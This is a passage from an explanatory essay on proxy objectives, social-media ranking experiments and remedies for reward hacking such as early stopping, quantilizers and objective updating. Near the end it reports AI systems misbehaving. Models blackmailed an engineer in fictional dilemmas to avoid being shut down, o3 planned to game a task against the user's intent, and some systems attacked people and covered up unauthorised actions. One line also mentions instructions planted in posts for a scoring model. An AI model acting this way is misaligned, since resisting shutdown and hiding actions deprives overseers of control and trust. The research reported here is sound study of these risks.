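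A model rewarded for giving varied answers could earn the reward by producing nonsense, since nonsense differs greatly from a sensible answer. Rewarding variety only among answers that meet a quality standard would prevent this simplest form of abuse. Developers also have to decide where they want variety, because everyone who asks when the polls close in the same town should get the same answer.

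The finding that variety does not reduce quality is weaker than it sounds, at least for the determinant method, because its quality score was the same reward the model was trained on. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers and found that reward models matched the average rating less well when people disagreed, or when several answers were about equally good. Open-ended requests produce many such cases, so a reward model may misjudge the unusual answers that a diversity reward encourages.

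## Putting societal values into ranking, and who chooses them

Designers can usually write a formula for fairness or diversity once they have picked a definition. Political hostility has no obvious formula, but social scientists have spent decades refining survey questions about it. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turned such questions into a score for social media posts, which they call a *societal objective function*, and ranked a feed by it. They and other researchers have since tried similar scores on real users' feeds. These experiments are the most direct tests so far of premise 4, that adding the missing values to an objective reduces the loss.

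### From a survey to a ranking

Jia and colleagues started with a measure of *anti-democratic attitudes* that political scientists had used in a study of 32,059 Americans. One of its eight parts is *partisan animosity*, or dislike of the other party's supporters. Three others are support for undemocratic practices, political violence and undemocratic candidates. The remaining four are opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, unwillingness to mix with the other party's supporters, and doubt about facts that favour the other party.

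The survey measures people's attitudes, so to rate posts the researchers wrote a *codebook*, a set of rules for judging how far a post would encourage each attitude in its readers. Each of the eight attitudes is rated from 1 to 3, giving a total between 8 and 24. For partisan animosity, a post starts at 1 and gains a point for calling the other party names and another for emotion or exaggeration. Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts this way, and their ratings agreed closely.

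They then gave the same rules to the language model GPT-4 as written instructions. On 200 posts not used to refine the instructions, the correlation between GPT-4's ranking and the human one was 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. Finally, they sorted the feed by total score alone, lowest first, instead of by engagement. Another version kept the engagement ranking but replaced high-scoring posts with low-scoring ones, which works like a constraint.

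The score is a rougher proxy than its name suggests. Under the rules for undemocratic practices, an insulting or emotional post gets a 2 even if it supports no such practice. The rules for political violence treat insults and emotion the same way, so one angry insult raises several ratings. A post that supports an undemocratic practice gets a 3 if it is also insulting and emotional, but the rules give no rating for a post that does so calmly. A politician who calmly calls for ignoring an election result might therefore keep a good place in the feed. GPT-4's agreement with the human raters on this part was slightly worse than chance, though the raters had given 99% of the test posts the lowest rating, so there was little variation on which to measure agreement.

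### What the score did to readers

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to one of six versions of a mock feed, each with 60 real political posts, or to no feed. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a 0-to-100 *feeling thermometer*. The table compares their animosity with that of those who saw the engagement-ranked feed.

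| What participants saw | Difference in animosity (points) |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 |
| Hostile posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 |
| Chronological feed | −4.8 |
| Hostile posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Hostile posts blurred behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 (not significant) |

Moving hostile posts to the bottom lowered animosity by about 0.25 standard deviations, and participants spent about as long on the feed and were no less satisfied with it. But a chronological feed did just as well, and people who saw no feed had the least animosity. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that engagement ranking does harm than that the new score helps. The changes came mainly from people with weak party loyalties. No version affected participants' own support for undemocratic practices, even though such support was part of the score.

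The researchers repeated the experiment in June 2023 with 558 new participants and added a feed sorted by GPT-4's ratings. Animosity averaged 69.3 after that feed and 74.8 after the engagement feed, again a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. GPT-4 could therefore replace the human raters for this purpose, and a platform has too many posts for people to rate by hand.

Participants in the first experiment spent about seven minutes on an entirely political feed and answered the questions immediately afterwards. Jia and colleagues cite estimates that politics makes up only about 2% of what people see on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. The same ranking should therefore have a weaker effect on an ordinary feed.

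### Trials on people's own feeds

Researchers can change a real feed without the platform's help by using a *browser extension*, a small program that intercepts and rearranges a website's posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used one on X in the summer before the 2024 US election. *Affective polarisation* means hostility towards the other party, rather than disagreement about policy. Their trial, which *Science* published in 2025, followed 1,256 people for ten days and left their feeds unchanged for the first three.

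A language model marked a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight anti-democratic attitudes. The extension pushed these posts far down the feeds of one group, who saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did and ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts, and people became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The estimates are imprecise, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees.

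People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but their conclusion that any effect would be small seems too confident. The repost rate was 0.46% among people who saw fewer hostile posts and 0.74% in the control group. The trial was too small to show whether this difference was due to chance, but a platform would want to know before risking more than a third of its reposts.

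A larger and much longer study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
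| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
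| Add News | Inserted articles from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

A change of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny, enough to move a typical person past about 1% of the population. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they cooled towards their own. The researchers compared this with the 2.1-degree change in the earlier X trial, but that figure measured only warmth towards opponents.

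The Challenge had ten main outcomes, and the fall in polarisation was significant at the 5% level. If none of the algorithms had any effect and the outcomes were unrelated, at least one outcome would reach that level by chance about 40% of the time. The estimated effects of all five algorithms were in the same direction. This is less reassuring than agreement between five separate experiments would be, because the researchers compared all five with the same control group. The agreement with Piccardi and colleagues' findings is probably the better reason to believe the result.

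The five algorithms together reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, but raised it on X by 0.32 minutes. The title of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, fits only X, and according to the announcement, nobody knows why the platforms differed. The X result suggests that X's own ranking was not the best available even at keeping people on the site. A company in that position could reduce hostility and increase the time users spend on its platform.

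Participants in the Challenge also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this effect came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which filled people's feeds with posts from accounts they did not follow. Trust in other people rose a little. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not make people better informed.

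This supports premise 4 only in part. Adding a value to the ranking slightly improved that value and slightly worsened something else. Whether people were better off overall depends on how much reducing polarisation matters relative to a pleasant feed, which the experiment can't determine.

Polarisation is itself a proxy. Many political scientists worry about it because they think it weakens democracy and can lead to violence, but others have found little evidence of this. In Jia and colleagues' first experiment and in the Challenge, people became less hostile without any detectable change in their support for undemocratic practices or violence, whichever the researchers measured. Perhaps those attitudes take longer to change, or perhaps a platform could optimise for warmth between the parties without making democracy safer.

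### A filter that made people lonelier

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, found that hiding toxic content worsened users' mental health, though many people would expect it to help. For six weeks, their extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that a classifier predicted at least a third of people would call toxic. Among the 664 participants, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the filtered group compared with the controls, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

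Some of the controls had an extension that hid the same proportion of posts at random, and their mental health did not change, so gaps in the feed can't explain the result. Of the possible causes the researchers examined, loneliness changed the most, rising by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was also greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics rather than friends. People can still learn what their friends are arguing about from a friend's rude post. Most of the hidden toxic political posts whose side could be identified came from the user's own side.

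The filter had a narrow objective and damaged well-being, which that objective left out. This is another example of premise 2, but with a social value as the objective instead of engagement. The sample was small, so the true effect may be smaller than 0.15. The Challenge's algorithm for moving toxic posts down had no such effect, possibly because people could still scroll to them.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest treating posts from friends more leniently than those from celebrities and institutions, or labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them. But in Jia and colleagues' experiment, blurring posts behind a warning made people much more likely to see the platform as a threat to free speech.

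Another approach limits the influence of people who post the most extreme material. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a trial with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Over the eight weeks around the 2024 election, each person saw a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed or a "diversified" one. The diversified feed demoted the most prolific posters and posts likely to be toxic, and favoured constructive posts.

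Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed and gave people a more accurate idea of how much others disapproved of toxic posts. After the election, its users also enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement feed's users did. The chronological feed also showed people less contentious material than the engagement feed. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results might differ on a more mixed network.

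A few people write a large share of toxic posts, so demoting prolific posters can reduce toxicity. This is harder to evade than a rule about wording, which they could get around by avoiding a few insults. But it would also demote a local reporter who posts every hour during a flood.

### What a browser extension cannot test

The trials with browser extensions, like the experiments with chronological feeds, changed only the participants' feeds, so politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently. If a platform adopted a new score, posters would learn what it rewarded.

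The Challenge's researchers expect this to help, because journalists and politicians would write more constructively to reach people, and less polarised readers would share less polarising posts. They also think their figures understate what a platform could achieve, because they could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. These expectations are plausible, but Facebook also hoped that its "meaningful social interactions" score would improve conversation, and political parties responded with angrier posts.

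Posters could rank higher under a hostility score by becoming less hostile, as the designers want, or by dropping the name-calling but keeping the contempt. A campaign team could have a language model rewrite each post until its score was low enough, at almost no cost. Jia and colleagues also warn of cruder attacks, such as putting instructions to the scoring model inside a post.

The platform's own ranking would also be a stronger optimiser. The Challenge's extension worked mainly with the 30 to 50 posts each platform had already selected, but a platform could search millions, and a wider search is more likely to find posts that the score misjudges. If the score's errors are light-tailed, Afrin and Shihab's limit on how far the winning post is overrated is nearly twice as high for a million posts as for 50. This calculation leaves out posts that people write to exploit the score, which would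 make the problem worse.

The extensions also worked on feeds that the platforms had already filtered for engagement. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, point out that if people engage more with the posts a new ranking promotes, the platform's algorithm may learn to supply more of them. This would create a feedback loop between the two systems, and a ten-day trial isn't enough to predict the results.

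A platform could find out much of this by introducing a new ranking in only some regions or communities, then comparing what people post as well as what they read. Several members of the Challenge's team are now building open-source feeds for Bluesky and related apps. If enough people choose those feeds, posters will have a reason to adapt to them, and researchers will be able to see how they do it.

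### Expert lists

Academics chose the values in all of these trials. They picked polarisation or toxicity because they considered it important and could measure it. A broader list of values would at least make it easier to notice what such a choice leaves out.

Stray and colleagues' 2024 list contains more than 30 values, including privacy, mental health, awe, tradition and environmental sustainability. They drew on a survey of AI ethics documents, a large study of BBC users and two other compilations, then held a workshop. Of the 29 participants who gave their affiliation beforehand, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities. Because nearly all the participants were based in the United States, the organisers added ideas from other sources, including African philosophical traditions that emphasise the bonds between people.

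Stray and colleagues did not claim that their list was universal, and it has no weights. It would have helped the designers of a toxicity filter, because it includes connection and belonging, which the filter seems to have damaged. But the designers could not have used it to decide how much toxicity to accept to protect those values. Stray and colleagues also note that many entries conflict. For example, free expression can make some people feel unsafe, and a platform that guesses a user's illness might offer useful help but would invade the user's privacy.

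### Letting users set the weights

Users could instead choose the values themselves. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a feed with a slider for each of the 19 basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, the same values Epstein and colleagues used to study X's algorithm. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. Users give each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum of their scores.

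Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, wealth a weight of −0.5 and everything else 0. A post about a charity that scores 5 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 5 − 1 = 4. A post boasting about a new car that scores 0 for caring and 6 for wealth gets −3. A cat photo that expresses neither value gets 0, so it ranks between them.

A post that contradicts a value scores 0 for it, just as an unrelated post does. So someone who gives tolerance a weight of 1 will see more posts praising tolerance, but the score won't place an intolerant post below the cat post.

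In a first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one ranked by a value they held strongly and one by X. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, 250 people set the value sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, but those who changed several recognised it only 62% of the time.

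People may also recognise a feed without wanting to use it, and each person used the system in only one session. Someone else still has to choose default weights for people who never touch the sliders. Stray and colleagues list designing controls that people actually use among the unsolved problems of recommender design.

User-set weights can also create *echo chambers*, in which people hear only views like their own. Someone could set the weights so that they never see a post in favour of tolerance, or of tradition. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far each person can move a value away from what the rest of the population sees. This would help keep people exposed to other values, but it would give them less control than unrestricted sliders.

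### Approval across divided groups

*Bridging* algorithms avoid choosing a particular value by promoting posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. Suppose 95% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans like one post, while 55% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans like another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, at 60% against 52.5%. A simple bridging rule that ranks posts by their approval in the less enthusiastic group would choose the second, because 50% of that group like it, compared with 25% for the first.

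Posters can't do well under this rule by pleasing only their own supporters, which makes it harder to exploit than a count of likes. So far, there is little evidence that the rule reduces hostility. The Challenge's Diverse Approval algorithm used a language model to predict which posts both parties would find valuable. It had no significant effect on polarisation by itself and reduced the time people spent on X. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes another experiment, in which a bridging algorithm increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. A different algorithm, designed to draw on the group's collective intelligence, made people's factual judgements more accurate.

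Bridging also requires someone to decide which divide matters. A feed that bridges Democrats and Republicans may bury a cause that both dislike, and many causes that are now widely accepted were once disliked by both. In *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, Bernstein, Christin and colleagues cite the political theorist Nancy Fraser's argument that marginalised groups need their own spaces where they can find each other and organise. Engagement ranking can help by connecting like-minded people, but it also makes these groups easier to harass.

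### Asking the public

None of these trials let the public decide together what the feed should favour. Bernstein and colleagues propose combining democratic participation with a bill of rights. For example, a randomly chosen group of users could receive evidence, take time to discuss it, and set priorities that the platform must follow within fixed limits. Their decision would have more legitimacy than one made by a company or a team of academics. But the process would be slow, and posters can change their tactics in a week.

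Even a well-run process might not produce a clear answer. Suppose three equally large groups rank accuracy, free expression and civility.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accuracy | Free expression | Civility |
| B | Free expression | Civility | Accuracy |
| C | Civility | Accuracy | Free expression |

A majority (A and C) puts accuracy above free expression. Another majority (A and B) puts free expression above civility, and a third majority (B and C) puts civility above accuracy. Whichever value is ranked first, two thirds of people would prefer a different one.

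Averaging people's weights always gives an answer, but it rewards exaggeration. Suppose nine people want civility to have a weight of 0.2 and one wants −1. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 0.08, so the nine can move it closer to 0.2 by overstating their weights. Using the median gives 0.2 and removes this incentive, at least for a single value, but it ignores how strongly the tenth person objects. Each method favours someone, so choosing a method is partly a choice of values. Jia and colleagues' score also involves such a choice, because it counts support for political violence no more heavily than distrust of people in general.

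Deliberation might work better for setting limits than for setting exact weights. People who disagree about how much civility matters may still agree that a feed should not promote threats, or that no user should lose all contact with opposing views.

### Paternalism and biased scores

Critics can reasonably ask what right a platform has to make its users feel warmer towards their political opponents. Anger is sometimes justified, and a feed that demotes it may protect people who deserve that anger. In the Challenge, Stray and colleagues answer that they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it. But it is hard to design a score that penalises moral outrage over false accusations without also penalising outrage over true ones.

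The objection is stronger when users can't see the change. In the X trial, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience. According to Northeastern University, Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, said "We didn't remove anything", explaining that removal might raise concerns about censorship. Yet in Jia and colleagues' own experiment, people objected to the visible warnings but not to the quiet reordering, perhaps only because they did not know about it. Participants in the trials had at least agreed to take part in research. A platform that made the same change for everyone could publish its rules and let people switch them off, though publishing them would also help posters exploit them.

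A score can also favour one party. Jia and colleagues found that reordering posts affected Democratic and Republican readers similarly, but this doesn't show that the score treated posts from the two parties alike. Two members of the research team provided the ratings used as the standard. Their close agreement shows that they applied the rules consistently, but the rules themselves could still favour one party. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may misread the way a particular community speaks.

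Designers could test for this by swapping the party names in otherwise identical posts and checking whether the scores change. This would reveal crude bias, but not disagreement about what counts as hostile. If one party's politicians really write more hostile posts, a fair score will demote more of their posts, and the party will call it biased. This is the same conflict as the one between demographic parity and equalised error rates, with political parties as the groups.

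The values themselves can also be skewed. Language models tend to reflect Western values, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that their scores may too. In 4,562 posts that people had rated, the model was on average slightly closer to the group's view than an individual rater was. This shows that it matched those raters, but a different group might have rated the posts differently.

### Engagement ranking has values too

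Bernstein and colleagues respond to such objections by arguing that feeds already embed values. Ranking by clicks and replies favours what holds an individual's attention, so designers who refuse to choose social values have still made a choice. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed some people's political opinions, which supports this argument whether or not anyone at X intended the effect.

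Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tried to measure which values engagement favours. In participants' X feeds, pleasure and novelty were the most prominent of the 19 values, and personal values as a group were more than twice as prominent as social ones. They did not compare the feeds with everything people had posted, so some of the pattern may reflect what people like to write about. When 47 participants could move all the sliders, the resulting order barely correlated with X's. Their feeds contained more posts about caring for others and showed a smaller increase in posts about status and wealth. People may choose more high-minded feeds in an experiment than they would in everyday use.

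The reply refutes the claim that engagement ranking is neutral, so a company that ranks by engagement has to defend its choice of values like anyone else. The reply doesn't show that any particular replacement is better. A chronological feed did as well as the hostility score in the first experiment, but it also reflects a choice of values because it favours whoever posts most often.

For now, companies mostly choose which values their ranking systems promote, but their measures of success limit that choice. Facebook once asked users which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a system to demote them. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the company cancelled the change because people used Facebook less.

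## Other remedies: restrain the optimiser or keep the objective open to correction

Even if all four premises hold, a richer objective may not be the best response, because premise 4 compares it only with a narrow objective. Developers could instead keep the narrow objective and limit how hard the system pursues it, or expect the objective to be wrong and arrange to correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommender system can be used to compare these approaches. Utility started at 16, fell to 14.1 when the system fully maximised revenue and engagement quality, and reached 17.3 when its designers added diversity to the objective.

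### Stopping early

Optimising an incomplete proxy often helps at first and does harm later, so developers could stop in between. They would have to choose when to stop without measuring the true goal. Karwowski and colleagues proved that developers can find a safe stopping point if they know roughly how far apart the proxy and the true goal are. The proof treats each goal as a direction, and *θ* is the largest angle that developers think possible between the two. After each training step, developers divide the gain in the proxy by the distance that the system's behaviour has moved. They stop when this rate falls below sin *θ* times the rate the system would achieve if its behaviour could move without constraint.

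The walker's proxy counts steps east, but its true goal counts north and east equally. The directions of the proxy and the true goal are 45 degrees apart, so the stopping threshold is sin 45°, or 0.71. In the open field, the walker gains one proxy point per unit of distance. Along the slanting wall, each point requires one step east and two south, a distance of 2.24, so the gain drops to 0.45 and the rule stops the walker at the wall. If north mattered only a fifth as much as east, the angle would be 11 degrees and the threshold 0.20. The walker would then correctly carry on, because the true goal would still be improving.

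The same geometry applies to the recommender, whose proxy and true goal are also 45 degrees apart. The rule stops it at (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility peaks at 20. Stopping there is better than adding diversity to the objective. But designers who wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees would let the system run until utility had fallen to about 16.4.

In Karwowski and colleagues' simulated worlds, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It lost this much because it stops as soon as any goal within the allowed angle might fall, even though most would still be rising. Most of the experiments also had no fall to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

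The guarantee still holds for a stronger optimiser as long as the estimate of the angle is right. Developers can estimate the angle by asking experts to judge samples of the system's behaviour. However, as a system gains new abilities, the proxy and the goal can differ in new ways, so an old estimate may become too small. Early stopping also works with a richer objective. Adding diversity to the recommender's proxy reduces the angle to 30 degrees, and stopping by the rule then gives a utility of 19.1 instead of 17.3.

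### Choosing at random among good options

A *quantilizer* takes possible actions from a base distribution, such as what a person would be likely to do, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks one at random from the top few per cent, instead of always taking the highest-ranked one. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it.

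Suppose an editor is equally likely to write any of 100 headlines, and software scores them from 1 to 100 by predicted clicks. For 99 of them, the score equals the headline's true value to the newspaper. The headline that scores 100 is libellous, and its true value is −1,000.

| How the headline is chosen | Average score | Average cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 40.5 |
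| At random from the top 50 | 75.5 | 20 | 55.5 |
| At random from the top 10 | 95.5 | 100 | −4.5 |
| Highest score | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Taylor proved that a quantilizer choosing from the top tenth causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one choosing from the top hundredth at most 100 times. This limit holds whatever the hidden harm is, even if nobody thought of libel. An objective that included a penalty for libel would do better, because the system could then safely choose the headline worth 99.

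Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar limit. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the *n* that the model writes, so any given answer is returned at most *n* times as often as it would be if the model wrote just one. This is a reason to keep *n* small, say ten rather than ten thousand, when the objective is doubtful.

The limit depends only on the share of actions the optimiser chooses from, not on how clever it is. A system that aims for a good-enough result might still build a maximiser to get it, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if people rarely would. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when they make many choices in a row, partly because the limits multiply. Choosing from the top tenth of actions can make one action 10 times as likely as it was, and a particular series of six actions a million times as likely. Coding agents can take hundreds of actions in a single task.

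Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with faulty proxies. A hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, and a car was supposed to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In a pinball game, players could raise their score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing, imitating only the recordings with the highest proxy scores.

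In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than programs that maximised the proxy. The robot that maximised its reward, for example, leaned over and fell. But when Carey compared the quantilizers with a program that imitated all the recordings, only the hopping robot clearly improved, and only when it learned from the top 1%. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Small samples may be one reason, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

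Carey also proved that a quantilizer's guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. Only the pinball task met this condition, because its hidden penalty could only lower the score. If the proxy might underrate good actions without limit, either plain imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee.

### Staying close to known behaviour

The usual penalty on a language model's drift, based on the KL divergence, can fail when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe a stricter penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2025. It compares how often the new policy and a trusted reference policy take each action in each situation. The system maximises

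proxy reward − *σ*√(1 − *r*²) × √*χ*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy and *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward there. *χ*² is a measure of the change in behaviour that rises very steeply when the new policy often does things the reference almost never did.

In Kwa and colleagues' example, a model learns to give a hugely overrated answer once in a thousand attempts. This barely raises the KL divergence, but √*χ*² is about 32,000. If *σ* is 1 and *r* is 0.5, the model would lose about 27,000 points for a gain of 100.

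Liu and colleagues considered every true reward that has a correlation of *r* with the proxy, and trained the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If the proxy rises by *p* standard deviations, they proved that the true reward rises by at least

*rp* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*χ*² − *p*²)

standard deviations. With *r* at 0.8 and *p* at 1, this is 0.8 when *χ*² is 1, 0.2 when it is 2, and −0.4 when it is 5. The same rise in the proxy is therefore safe if the system achieved it with a small change in behaviour, but not if it needed a large one.

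Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including versions of the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. It beat Laidlaw and colleagues' method on worst-case reward and did about as well on the true reward, so the extra caution seems to have done little harm. In a language-model task, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case reward than the new method. The worst-case result is unsurprising, since the method trains for worst-case reward. Developers also have to guess *r*, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

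One version of the method combines restraint with a richer objective. Developers list the things that might matter, such as speed and acceleration, without giving them weights, and the system plans for the worst-case weights. This version did best when the list was complete. When Liu and colleagues judged it by things missing from the list, it did worse, while the version without a list hardly changed. So a list of values is useful if it is complete, but general caution better protects values that nobody listed.

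The guarantee covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows. Systems trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty still strayed into situations that the reference policy never reached, because the network that estimated the change in behaviour had too little training. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by training the network longer, but a stronger optimiser would be more likely to find any remaining errors. Staying close to the reference policy also rules out good new ideas, because the penalty applies to a proof that no existing system would find just as it does to an exploit.

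### Treating the objective as evidence

A system could also treat its objective as evidence of what its designers wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed this in 2017 and called it *inverse reward design*. The designers presumably chose the objective because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, so it is strong evidence of what they want in those situations but much weaker evidence of what they want in new ones.

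For example, a newspaper tests a recommender on its own articles, which are all accurate, and tells it to maximise clicks. The designers might want any clicks, or only clicks on accurate articles, and the tests are consistent with both. Later the system has to rank posts from the public. A false post would get 10 clicks and an accurate one 7, but if accuracy matters, the false post is worth −20. A system that averages over the two possibilities will choose the accurate post if it puts the chance that accuracy matters above 10%. A system that prepares for the worst case will always choose the accurate post, and one that can ask questions could ask the designers which they want.

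The true goal has to be among the possibilities that the system considers. If nobody included accuracy, the system can't discover it by reasoning about clicks. Designers using inverse reward design therefore still need a broad list of values, but they don't need to fix the weights in advance.

This remedy could become more effective with more capable systems, because they should be better at working out what people meant. But they must also act on what they infer. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged that its plan to game a task went against the user's intention, but training had not made it act on that judgement.

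### Updating the objective

People can also correct the objective while the system is running. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this by letting people inspect the world at regular intervals, then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. Inspections alone don't guarantee a good outcome, because a careless system might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first one. In the worst case, therefore, people do best to switch it off immediately.

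They therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning it lowers an unmeasured attribute only to raise a measured one. People then choose the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of room used. In the recommender's starting state of (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement quality are the right proxy because each has a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, so people should switch the system off.

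Another approach is to forbid the system from changing anything that the proxy leaves out. In the recommender example, this restriction alone achieves nothing, because raising revenue or quality requires reducing diversity or well-being. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that combining the restriction with regular updates to the proxy leads to the best possible state, provided that no attribute brings increasing returns. At each update, people choose the most and the least sensitive attributes as the proxy, and the system holds the others fixed. Trading diversity for revenue takes the recommender to (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. Trading well-being for quality then takes it to (5, 5, 5, 5).

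| Remedy | State reached | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| Forbid changes to diversity and well-being | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |
| Add diversity to the objective | (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0) | 17.3 |
| Add diversity and stop early | (3.8, 3.8, 7.3, 4.1) | 19.1 |
| Stop early | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| Update the proxy, then switch off | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

The table overstates how well stopping and updating work, because its results depend on designers knowing the angle exactly or being able to judge at every inspection how much each attribute matters. Designers who could judge community well-being that precisely could put it in the objective and reach 20 directly. In practice, updating has an advantage because designers might notice that well-being has become a serious problem long before they can write a formula for it.

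Updating the objective works less well as the optimiser gets faster. Each proxy is safe only near the state for which people chose it, so if the system changes the world twice as fast, people have to check the proxy twice as often. Facebook's correction for teasing headlines, for example, had not solved the problem after two years. The system must also let people change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this condition but do not show how to meet it.

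### Explaining the reasons

Developers can also describe in words what they want and why, instead of reducing it to a score. Anthropic does this in Claude's *constitution*, a multifaceted objective that covers many values and leaves the model to weigh them in each case rather than combining them by a fixed rule.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training models to follow it. Anthropic had earlier found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests after different kinds of training.

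| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also reasoning about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice was much less like the tests than the near-copies were, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on near-copies. It also gave the best result on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour, where training on near-copies had not reduced misbehaviour. Developers who trained on near-copies would therefore have improved their test score but lost their means of detecting the misbehaviour that remained.

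The quality of the explanations mattered greatly. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step misbehaviour was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although none of the stories was about blackmail. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

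Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful view from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems had meanwhile attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Lindsey also wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to check whether a model is acting on the principles it was taught.

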